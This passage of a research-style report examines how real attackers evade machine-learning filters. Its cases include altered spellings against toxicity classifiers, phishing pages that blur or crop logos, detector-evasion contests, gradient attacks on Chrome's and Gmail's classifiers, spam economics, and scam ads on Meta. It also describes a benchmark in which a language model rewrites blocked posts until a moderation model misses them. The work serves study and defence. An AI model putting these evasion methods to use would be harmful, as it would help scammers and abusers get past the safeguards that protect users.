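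Defenders can also use sound. Anthro succeeded 71% to 82% of the time against an ordinary model, but only 2% to 15% of the time against a classifier that read words by their sound. That classifier did badly against an attack combining Anthro with TextBugger, because many of TextBugger's typing errors change how a word sounds.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took toxic comments from a public collection and replaced one important word in each with a spelling that people had used online, rather than searching for the best spelling against each classifier. Paid reviewers then threw out the unconvincing ones, which left 1,339 sentences. Perspective recognised 81% of the original comments and 67% of the altered ones. The spellings are real, but the researchers inserted them, and the people who wrote the comments might have disguised more words or none.

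Ye and colleagues also retried four machine-made alterations that had fooled Perspective in earlier research. One of them, writing "idiiot" for "idiot", had lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. In 2022 the same altered comment scored 0.88, and all four scored above 0.5, the usual threshold. Four examples are too few to measure progress, but they show how quickly a published trick can stop working.

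People sometimes alter spellings for emphasis ("brooooo") or as an insult ("democRATs"), and would probably do so even if there were no filters. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings, therefore does not count every alteration as an adversarial example. Counting odd spellings on a platform would overstate how many people are trying to evade its filter.

### Rewriting after every failure

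*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who keeps revising a blocked post, which a test with a fixed set of spellings can't do. It started with 5,002 real posts that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms before users reported them. A language model rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, changing its approach after seeing which versions a second model had caught. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. By the end, most of the rewrites got past even leading commercial models while keeping a meaning that a person could recognise. Smaller models generally did worse, and training them on real moderation decisions helped little.

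The test covered only Chinese text and did not measure how often the models flagged harmless posts. A language model judged whether each rewrite kept its meaning, although a comparison with human judgements suggested that this model was, if anything, too strict. The simulated user faced no penalty for failing. On a real platform, a user who fails repeatedly can lose the account, which matters much more to a creator with half a million followers than to a spammer who bought an account for 4 cents.

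## Do real attackers use the methods of adversarial machine-learning research?

Most of the attackers described so far worked by trial and error, trying a new spelling, picture or account and keeping whatever got through. Researchers more often compute gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the classifier's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals have little use for such methods. The six researchers came from two universities, two security companies and Meta. In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese and colleagues trace the project to a July 2022 seminar, where people from industry kept telling the academics that "real attackers guess".

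They first searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence of an incident that involved gradients. This is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because a phisher who beats a filter has no reason to report it and the filter's owner may never find out.

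### A month of doubtful phishing pages

The researchers sought better evidence from a security company that runs a commercial phishing detector. The detector takes a screenshot of a web page and uses several image classifiers to compare the page's logo, appearance and login form with those of well-known brands. Human analysts review pages whose scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave an uncertain score to 9,174 of those aimed at the 40 most imitated websites. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so confused the detector without any trick, because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example by showing a new logo. Later studies nevertheless cite the 9,174 pages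 as evasions.

The 100 candidates used these tricks:

| What the phisher did | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped part of the page or logo | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
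| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Covered part of the page | 3 |

Some pages combined several tricks, so the numbers add up to more than 100. Blurring, cropping and stretching make it harder for OCR software to read the company's name, as speckles and broken letters did in the image spam of 2006. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". Six had neither a name nor a logo, which left the detector with little to compare.

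A phisher could in principle use gradients to decide what to blur, so the simplicity of these tricks doesn't prove how anyone chose them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, where they ask "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They say they could be certain only by asking the attacker, though digital forensics might one day help. They think gradients are unlikely because blurring a logo takes so much less effort.

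### Why it is hard to experiment on Facebook

An attacker without a copy of a classifier needs a clear answer to each query, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam system at Facebook that rarely gives one.

The system has four layers. The automation layer checks for scripts and bots, so it tends to stop anyone who submits many variations in a short time. The access layer checks for fake and stolen accounts. The activity layer examines how an account behaves, including how fast it posts and whom it contacts. Only the application layer analyzes the content itself, with classifiers for things like nudity and hate speech. Researchers usually attack these classifiers, but a spammer reaches them only after getting past the other three layers.

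Suppose the watch seller posts 50 versions of an advertisement and Facebook removes 30. Facebook may have removed them because of the wording, the speed of posting or the age of the account. It can also respond to the same post in different ways, by removing it, banning the user, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting to see what happens next. If an account looks suspicious but the evidence is too weak for a ban, Facebook may quietly lower the account's posting limit. The seller therefore can't easily tell which change to the advertisement helped.

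Accounts for such an experiment can be cheap, so the seller's real difficulty is that the results would be so hard to interpret.

One of the researchers worked at Meta, and the description includes no figures for how much spam each layer stops. According to the description, bulk spammers stand out because few people buy fake sunglasses from a stranger, so a spammer has to post far more than an ordinary user does. A spammer who posts rarely and behaves like everyone else is harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few spammers to do this, because imitating an ordinary user takes a lot of effort and each post still earns very little.

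Staff at the security company Sophos gave similar reasons on Twitter in July 2022 for not making adversarial examples the company's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of its AI team, said detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He also bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if criminals used them at scale. He thought the expensive part was building a tool whose attacks were varied enough to share no recognisable marks. Storm's operator had to solve the same problem with spam templates.

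Battista Biggio, who led the 2007 study of image spam, took the other side. He agreed that norms were of little use against a real malware detector, but argued that an automated search for changes that work could still find blind spots in complex systems. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point. Berlin worried about criminals who attack at scale, while researchers usually imagine a subtle attacker.

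### Contests in evading detectors

In the summer of 2021 a group of technology companies held a contest that came closer to a real attack than most laboratory tests. Entrants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors each gave every page a probability of being phishing, which entrants could see. A probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had made.

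| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two researchers from Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it uses. The person who came third used almost twice as many queries as the winners, but worked alone and finished a month earlier. Both relied on their knowledge of how web pages are built, which a count of queries does not measure. Nobody recorded how many hours any team worked, so the dates give only a rough idea of the effort.

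The winners said they first considered building their own copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leading team had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because that score appeared a day before the contest ended and the winners submitted nine successful pages seven hours later. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its work, which used far more queries but may have taken less human effort. A criminal who could query a detector freely might prefer that method.

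The contest's rules make it limited evidence about criminals. It rewarded teams for making few queries, which discouraged methods that need many, such as estimating gradients from a detector's outputs. Entrants also had more help than a real filter would give them, since they received an exact probability for each query and could keep trying.

A malware contest in 2020 had a similar result. Some entrants built detectors, and others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted, and its designers had added a defence against people who were testing it. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program, which they described as a simple, well-known technique.

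Evasion was less complete for the team that came third in the 2022 phishing contest. Gao, Ampel and Samtani scored 46 out of 80 points by disguising the phishing pages' source code and making it overlap with that of harmless pages.

### Do evasive pages still fool people?

A phisher gains nothing by getting a page past a detector if everyone who sees it recognises the fraud. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages and 2 genuine ones. The phishing pages had scored too low for a commercial detector to block them automatically. Participants thought they were taking a survey about website content. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand.

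The average answer was about 4 for all the phishing pages and about 4.5 for the first five, which were among the most convincing. People with a strong interest in IT were as trusting as everyone else at the start but became more sceptical as cruder pages appeared.

These figures probably overstate how well evasive pages work. Most of the hundreds of pages the security company supplied were poorly made, and the researchers deliberately included some of the convincing ones. The question was also ambiguous, since someone who suspects an Instagram page is fake might still agree that it shows Instagram. The study included no ordinary phishing pages, so it can't show whether evading a detector makes a page less convincing.

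*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judge ordinary and evasive phishing pages. The researchers recruited 470 Americans and told them the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. Half judged ordinary phishing pages and half judged evasive ones, with genuine pages mixed in for both groups. Some of the evasive pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. The researchers made the rest by altering phishing pages so that a detector they had trained missed them.

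| Type of page | Judgements that correctly called it phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Evasive pages made by real phishers | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: new background picture | 50% |
| Altered by the researchers: small pictures at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by the researchers: password visible | 56% |
| Altered by the researchers: typing errors | 85% |

The 51% for ordinary phishing is better than guessing, because the same people wrongly called only 14% of the genuine pages phishing.

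Typing errors were by far the worst disguise. Readers may tolerate a misspelt "Viagra" from an unknown seller, but they expect correct spelling from PayPal. People paid much less attention to pictures. Only 3 of the 89 comments analysed on pages with a new background mentioned the background. A phisher can therefore be safer changing a large part of the screen than getting one letter wrong.

Real phishers' pages that used the tricks fooled people 37% of the time, while ordinary phishing pages fooled them 49% of the time. If the tricks alone caused the difference, a phisher who used them would lose about a quarter of the potential victims. The phisher would still gain victims overall if the tricks got the page past filters at least a third more often (49 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.32). But these were different pages, and the phishers who used the tricks may have been worse designers.

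Both studies also found that knowing a brand didn't protect people. In the first, people familiar with a brand were slightly more likely to trust the fake page. In the second, people who often visited a brand's website made slightly more mistakes about it, which Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect was due to overconfidence.

### Technical attacks on Chrome and Gmail

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Most (63%) used images in their experiments, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network break-ins. One in five included an experiment on a system in real use. Two later studies tried gradient-based attacks on such systems, and both attacks worked.

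Google's Chrome browser checks web pages for phishing with a blocklist, an older classifier and a newer one that looks at a screenshot. For *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the newer classifier recognised. They used gradients to alter the pages' appearance slightly, and the classifier then missed all 135. The researchers judged that ordinary users would find the changes hard to notice, though a user study would be better evidence. Two fairly simple defences let the classifier recognise most of the altered pages again.

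This is close to the norm-bounded attack described in the first section, and it was practical because Chrome runs the classifier on the user's computer, where an attacker can study it. Chrome could still block an altered page once its address was on the blocklist. An older technique still worked against the other classifier.

The second study concerned malicious email attachments. Thorough scanning is too slow and expensive for Gmail to run every scanner on every file. Gmail therefore uses a classifier called Magika to help identify each file's type, so that a PDF, for example, goes to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, changed 13 bytes in malicious files and fooled Magika in 90% of cases. A misidentified file could then go to the wrong scanner. Gmail might still have caught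 some of those files later, but the researchers, with Google's permission, sent malware only to themselves and showed that it could get through the whole system this way.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers had full knowledge of the model. They worked with Google's engineers on a defence that Gmail has since adopted. Against the improved classifier, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

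A limit on the number of changed bytes is an ℓ0 limit, like the one-pixel budget in the earlier example. Nasr and colleagues explain that real malware authors face no such limit. Nobody looks at the bytes, and a file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as malicious as one with 10 if it still works. The researchers count bytes to compare defences, and because a classifier that fails after 13 changes is clearly fragile.

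Nasr and colleagues agree that very few cases are known of criminals using gradients to do harm. They think this is mainly because using gradients is rarely the easiest method. Writing malware also takes different skills from attacking a classifier. They present Gmail as an exception, because fooling Magika was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner, which is usually laborious.

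In both studies, the researchers could examine the classifier on their own computers. Spammers have had that advantage too. Cutwail's customers, for example, tested their messages on a private copy of SpamAssassin, but they used it to reword the messages and try again. An attacker with a copy of a model has less need to interpret confusing responses from Facebook. Gradients are therefore most likely to be useful against classifiers that companies publish or install on customers' devices.

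Companies can also have an AI model judge each message. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well such judges resisted manipulation varied with the task. On phishing, the clearest weaknesses were in two specialised systems rather than in general-purpose language models.

### The evasions that nobody catches

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in network traffic, still reports no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that intruders normally can't see inside such software or query it. But the paper did not search for new cases, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence if such attacks would go unnoticed.

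The 100 phishing pages all came from the pages with uncertain scores. If a phisher had used gradients successfully, the page would have received a low score and been let through without an analyst seeing it, so it would not be among the 100.

Suppose phishers put up 1,000 pages with simple tricks and 100 made with gradients. The detector gives an uncertain score to 10% of the simple pages but only 1% of the gradient pages, because gradients are better at lowering the score. The analysts then receive 100 simple pages and 1 gradient page. Gradient pages are about 9% of the attacks but only about 1% of what the analysts see. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

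The phishing emails that Boulila and colleagues studied don't have this bias, because they had passed every filter before an employee reported them. An alteration that people can't see would not make an employee less likely to report a message. But the sample leaves out every message that the recipient ignored or was completely fooled by.

In the 2019 study of pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media, researchers found the advertisements with their own program, so their sample included pictures that had got past every existing detector they tried. Their failure to find any imperceptible changes is therefore better evidence than the phishing pages, but it covers only one kind of advertiser in 2018.

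## What does evasion cost, and what does it earn?

A new trick is worthwhile for the watch seller only if it earns more than it costs. Forums such as Spamdot show what spammers paid to send their messages. It is harder to find the conversion rate, which is the share of messages that lead to a sale, an infection or another result the sender wants. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) remarked that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer", and found a way to do this without sending any extra spam.

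### Taking over part of Storm

The researchers used Storm, the botnet that some of them had already infiltrated to study its templates. Its operators' master servers issued orders, which proxy bots passed to the worker bots that sent the spam. An infected computer became a proxy if outside computers could connect to it. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and added software that could change the orders passing through them.

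The proxy software replaced the links in Storm's dictionaries with links to the researchers' websites. It also added test addresses to the mailing lists, then deleted them from the workers' delivery reports so that Storm's operators wouldn't notice. A total of 75,869 workers connected to the proxies.

One of the websites was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, so the researchers never collected anyone's name or card number. They counted each click as an attempted purchase. Two other campaigns tricked people into installing Storm by offering an electronic greeting card. For these, the researchers substituted a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

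Kanich and colleagues argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because the bots would have sent the same people the same emails anyway, and anyone who clicked now reached a safe website.

The researchers also had to separate customers from security companies' crawlers. They put a different code in each pharmacy link and excluded visitors who used several codes or whose browsers neither loaded images nor ran JavaScript. Crawlers made 87% of the requests to the pharmacy site, excluding requests for images.

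### From 350 million emails to 28 orders

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fools' Day card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

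Mail servers accepted 23.8% of the pharmacy emails. About one email in 33,000 produced a visit, and one in 12.4 million produced an order. The greeting cards did much better, with one infection for every 265,000 ordinary cards and one for every 178,000 April Fools' Day cards, according to CCIED's *Spamalytics* web page. The difference arose mainly on the websites, where a free greeting card was easier to accept than a $100 order. About 8% of visitors to the greeting-card sites ran the program, while only 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy something.

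The researchers couldn't tell how many of the accepted emails reached an inbox, because they didn't know what filters most recipients had. They could measure this only for their test accounts. The table gives the results for the pharmacy emails.

| Filter | Share that reached the inbox | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Barracuda device at the researchers' university | 0.131% | 1 in 760 |
| Gmail | 0.00683% | 1 in 14,600 |
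| Yahoo | 0.00173% | 1 in 58,000 |
| Hotmail | None | None |

Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services based on one campaign. The Barracuda device was also set slightly more leniently than usual.

Most of the pharmacy's visitors probably had weaker filters than these. If everyone had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and 44% of their recipients would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. Some people may have clicked on links in their junk folders, but the researchers also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection and together had a lot of users. Storm would have lost few sales if Gmail's filter had improved further.

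### How much was Storm earning?

The 28 orders, all but one for "male-enhancement" products, came to $2,731.88, or about $105 a day ($144 on each of the 19 days the campaign was active). The researchers estimated that their proxies handled 1.5% of Storm's workers. If the other workers did equally well, the pharmacy campaign was taking in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on active days. If it were active every day, it would take in about $3.5 million a year.

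An IBM researcher had claimed that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". The new estimate was far lower, but very uncertain. With only 28 orders, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or almost 50% higher by chance alone. An error in the 1.5% would change the total proportionally. The annual figure also assumes that the campaign never paused. Using the average over all 26 days instead would give about $2.6 million a year. Some orders might have failed at payment, while satisfied customers might have bought again. Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their conversion rates to other spam.

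The spammer wouldn't have kept all of this money. Most spammers worked for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shops and paid a commission on each sale. The researchers assumed a commission of about half, which would leave the spammer $1.75 million a year.

### A formula for profit

The spammer's profit depends on five numbers:

profit = N × (d × r × v − k)

Here N is the number of messages sent, d is the share that mail servers accept, and r is the number of sales per accepted message. The spammer earns v from each sale and pays k to send each message.

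The pharmacy campaign sent 347,590,389 messages (N), of which 23.8% (d) were accepted. Those 82.7 million accepted messages led to 28 sales, so r was about one in 3 million. The average order was $97.57, so a 50% commission makes v about $48.80. If the spammer hires a botnet at $100 per million messages, the bottom of Spamdot's price range, k is $0.0001.

The spammer would earn $1,366 in commission and pay $34,759 for delivery, a loss of more than $33,000. Even a spammer who owned the pharmacy and got its drugs for nothing would lose about $32,000. With a 50% commission, the campaign would make money only if delivery cost less than $3.93 per million. Kanich and colleagues reached a similar figure, saying that a price of $80 per million would have to be 20 times lower, or $4.

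Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suspected its operators were sending it on their own behalf. The pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email providers as the greeting cards, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. Unlike Storm's smaller campaigns, both also used addresses taken from infected computers.

A botnet owner pays almost nothing to send another million messages, because other people supply the computers and electricity. The main cost is labour, which Kanich and colleagues put at roughly "two or three good programmers". The next table assumes three programmers, each on an invented salary of $100,000 a year, and shows what happens if filters halve the share of messages delivered.

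| | Income | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired botnet, one campaign | $1,366 | $34,759 | −$33,393 |
| The same, with half as many delivered | $683 | $34,759 | −$34,076 |
| Owner of the botnet, one year | $1,750,000 | $300,000 | $1,450,000 |
| The same, with half as many delivered | $875,000 | $300,000 | $575,000 |

The owner's profit falls by 60%, because the owner still pays the programmers in full, but the business survives. An owner with spare capacity can recover the lost sales by sending twice as many messages. Kanich and colleagues think filters pushed spammers to send more. A spammer who hires the botnet has to pay for the extra messages, so a campaign that was just breaking even would lose money.

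At $100 per million emails, Storm's operators could have earned about 25 times as much by renting out the botnet for this campaign as by sending their own pharmacy spam, though they probably couldn't have found enough customers at that price. Bulk rental was much cheaper on Spamdot, where a monthly rate of $10,000 works out at $3.33 per million for a customer who used the botnet's full capacity every day. At Storm's conversion rate, that customer would make a profit of about $1,800 a month, before paying for domains and address lists.

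The researchers concluded that spammers' profit margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt them. Filters reduce the number of messages delivered, and defenders can also try to stop spammers from collecting payment.

### Few banks, many domains

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam. They visited the websites and identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 went through at least as far as the bank's approval.

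Their card issuer could see which bank handled each payment for the seller. There were only 13 banks, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure is a share of spam volume, not sales value, and it assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

Spammers relied heavily on a few domain sellers too, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. But spammers could easily switch sellers, buy a new domain for less than $1 and rent new web servers on demand. A new bank account for card payments usually took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes were still using the same banks. Most of the others had moved to another bank on the original list, and only one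 new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay the listed banks for certain kinds of online purchase. Test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could find new banks. The researchers expected political difficulties but pointed out that American card issuers already blocked some payments to gambling sites.

### What happened when brands complained

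Software and drug companies soon began to pressure the banks in a different way. A company would order a counterfeit of its own product and report the sale to the card network, which would trace the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine. Each order cost the company a few tens of dollars. The seller could lose far more, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. In many cases, a seller whose account was closed stood to lose more than $1 million.

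For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues completed 429 purchases over two years from 40 affiliate programmes, which used 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the researchers looked at every account that had gone out of use and recorded what happened at the next purchase from the same programme.

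| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, sellers rarely stayed with the same bank. Pharmacies usually found another one, but software sellers had more trouble, though 16 accounts is a small sample and some sellers may have refused later orders because they suspected the researchers.

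Other evidence suggests that the software trade collapsed. One large software company had pursued every programme, complaining about each new account as it appeared. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the business was nearing its end, and a week later reported, with some exaggeration, that all the software programmes had closed. At least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to object.

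The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. They found several ways to adapt, most of which cost them sales:

- Some telephoned new customers or asked for photo ID, to keep out investigators. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were now being completed.
- Some served only existing customers. An earlier study had found that repeat orders could make up 30% of sales, so this could mean giving up the other 70%.
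- Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, a name that fewer customers would recognise.
- Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of pharmacy payments had the wrong category code in 2010, and close to 70% did in the last two months of the study. Banks that discovered this often closed the account at once.

These losses affect a botnet's owner as much as they affect a spammer who rents one. If a demand for photo ID cut Storm's completed orders by 90%, the owner's annual commission would fall from $1.75 million to $175,000, less than the programmers' assumed wages. Filters would have to block 90% of the messages now getting through to reduce the commission by the same amount.

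Some sellers who had lost their card accounts turned to bank transfers, Western Union or Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues found that software sellers had little success with alternatives. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) reports a similar problem at VDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers. VDOS switched to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal. Its leaked database, covering July 2014 to July 2016, showed that customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch too. Cryptocurrency is more familiar now, and a scammer who persuades a victim to send it needs no merchant account. The evidence that payment pressure works is therefore strongest for shops whose customers expect to pay by card.

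### When the defender sells the advertising

Scam advertisers pay the platform that is supposed to stop their ads, unlike spammers, who don't pay Gmail to deliver their messages. In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents that showed how the company weighed income from scam ads against the harm. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists the article among the winning work.

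According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from those ads alone.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. The standard can be expressed as a ratio. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs the company W, failing to ban a fraudster costs it M, and the probability of fraud is p. A ban makes sense when

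p × M > (1 − p) × W

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal if W is 19 times M (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A company that chose its threshold this way would consider one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed fraudsters. The victims' losses count towards M only if they cost the company something, for example through fines or users who leave. The fraudster's payments for ads reduce M.

Meta had a milder penalty for suspected scammers below the threshold. It made them bid more to win auctions for ad space, which raises k in the profit formula. This can drive out a scam that barely makes a profit, but one that earns a lot from each victim can absorb the higher price, and Meta then collects more for each ad. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

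According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take action that would reduce Meta's revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, about seven weeks' income from the higher-risk scam ads.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8%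 in 2027.

A second Reuters article, from December 2025, suggests that Meta could reduce these ads quickly when it tried. Scams and other banned ads made up about 19% of its advertising revenue from China in 2024. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team and again allowed new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

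Several lawsuits now aim to make scam ads more expensive for Meta. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and Meta's profits from the ads. It also accuses Meta of opposing rules that would make advertisers prove who they are. It alleges that a banned advertiser needs only a new email address or phone number to return, and those can cost a few cents.

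Meta argues that it never promised users complete protection from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). It also relies on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from many claims over what other people post. The Consumer Federation disputes that the law protects Meta in this case, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In August 2026, a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in another case, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Two financial professionals had sued because scammers used their identities in Facebook ads to promote shares, much as the stock spammers of 2007 had promoted them by email.

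## What do these contests show that norm-bounded research leaves out?

The watch seller judges an attack by what it earns. A norm-bounded attacker has the narrower task of changing a given input, within a fixed limit, so that one classifier gets it wrong. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers fit that description, and sorted attackers into five kinds, from the most restricted to the least restricted.

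| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change: a given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change: a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that seems normal to a person | A television advert with hidden orders for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the payload | Spam or malware |
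| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

How much an attacker can alter content depends partly on who sees it. People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border because they want to see the fight. Gilmer and colleagues regard these viewers as colluding with the attacker. TikTok users who learn what "corn" means are colluding in the same way. A phishing victim doesn't know about the deception, so a phisher's page has to look normal as well as collect passwords.

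People who re-uploaded the Christchurch video had to preserve a particular recording. Spammers have more freedom because they can use any message that delivers the advertisement.

Some attackers don't fit any of the five kinds. Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by making the classifier mislabel something. They warn that a game based on this assumption may leave out something important about the system's security if the attacker has an easier route. Easier routes include cloaking, replacing a banned account, and persuading a bank's customer to make the payment.

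### The search for a realistic case

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that somebody would have reason to attack, and where the attack would fail if anyone could see the change to the input. They found no convincing example. They did find many cases where subtlety helps, because an unnoticed attack can go on for longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change that works can use a more obvious one, or start from a different input.

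Papers on defences commonly used examples such as altered stop signs and cheques. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Altering a cheque so that software misreads the amount would achieve little, because the bank would reverse the payment once a teller looked at the picture.

The 2023 attack on Chrome's phishing classifier was closer to a realistic case, because a phisher would prefer that visitors notice nothing. Even there, the changes did not need to be subtle, since people in the experiment by Yuan, Hao and colleagues fell for phishing pages with a new background picture about as often as for ordinary ones.

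A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole photograph one pixel to the side is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixels, so it counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. If the picture were made of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, every pixel would change by the full 255 levels.

### One assumption at a time

The standard problem gives the attacker a starting point, but Cutwail's customers wrote their own messages and could discard any draft that SpamAssassin flagged. Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler method, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Against a classifier that errs on 2% of ordinary inputs, this takes 50 attempts on average. Twitter users did something similar for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures.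 Phishers may do it without knowing, since about 4,500 of the pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined had confused the commercial detector without any apparent trick.

The second assumption is that the change must be small, but advertisers on Chinese platforms tinted their pictures green and covered parts of them with stickers.

Robust accuracy also counts each starting input only once, whereas a spammer can keep trying variants and then send the successful one to millions of people. If a filter stops 99% of a spammer's variants, the spammer needs about 100 attempts to find one that works. Copies of that variant then get through until the filter learns to recognise it.

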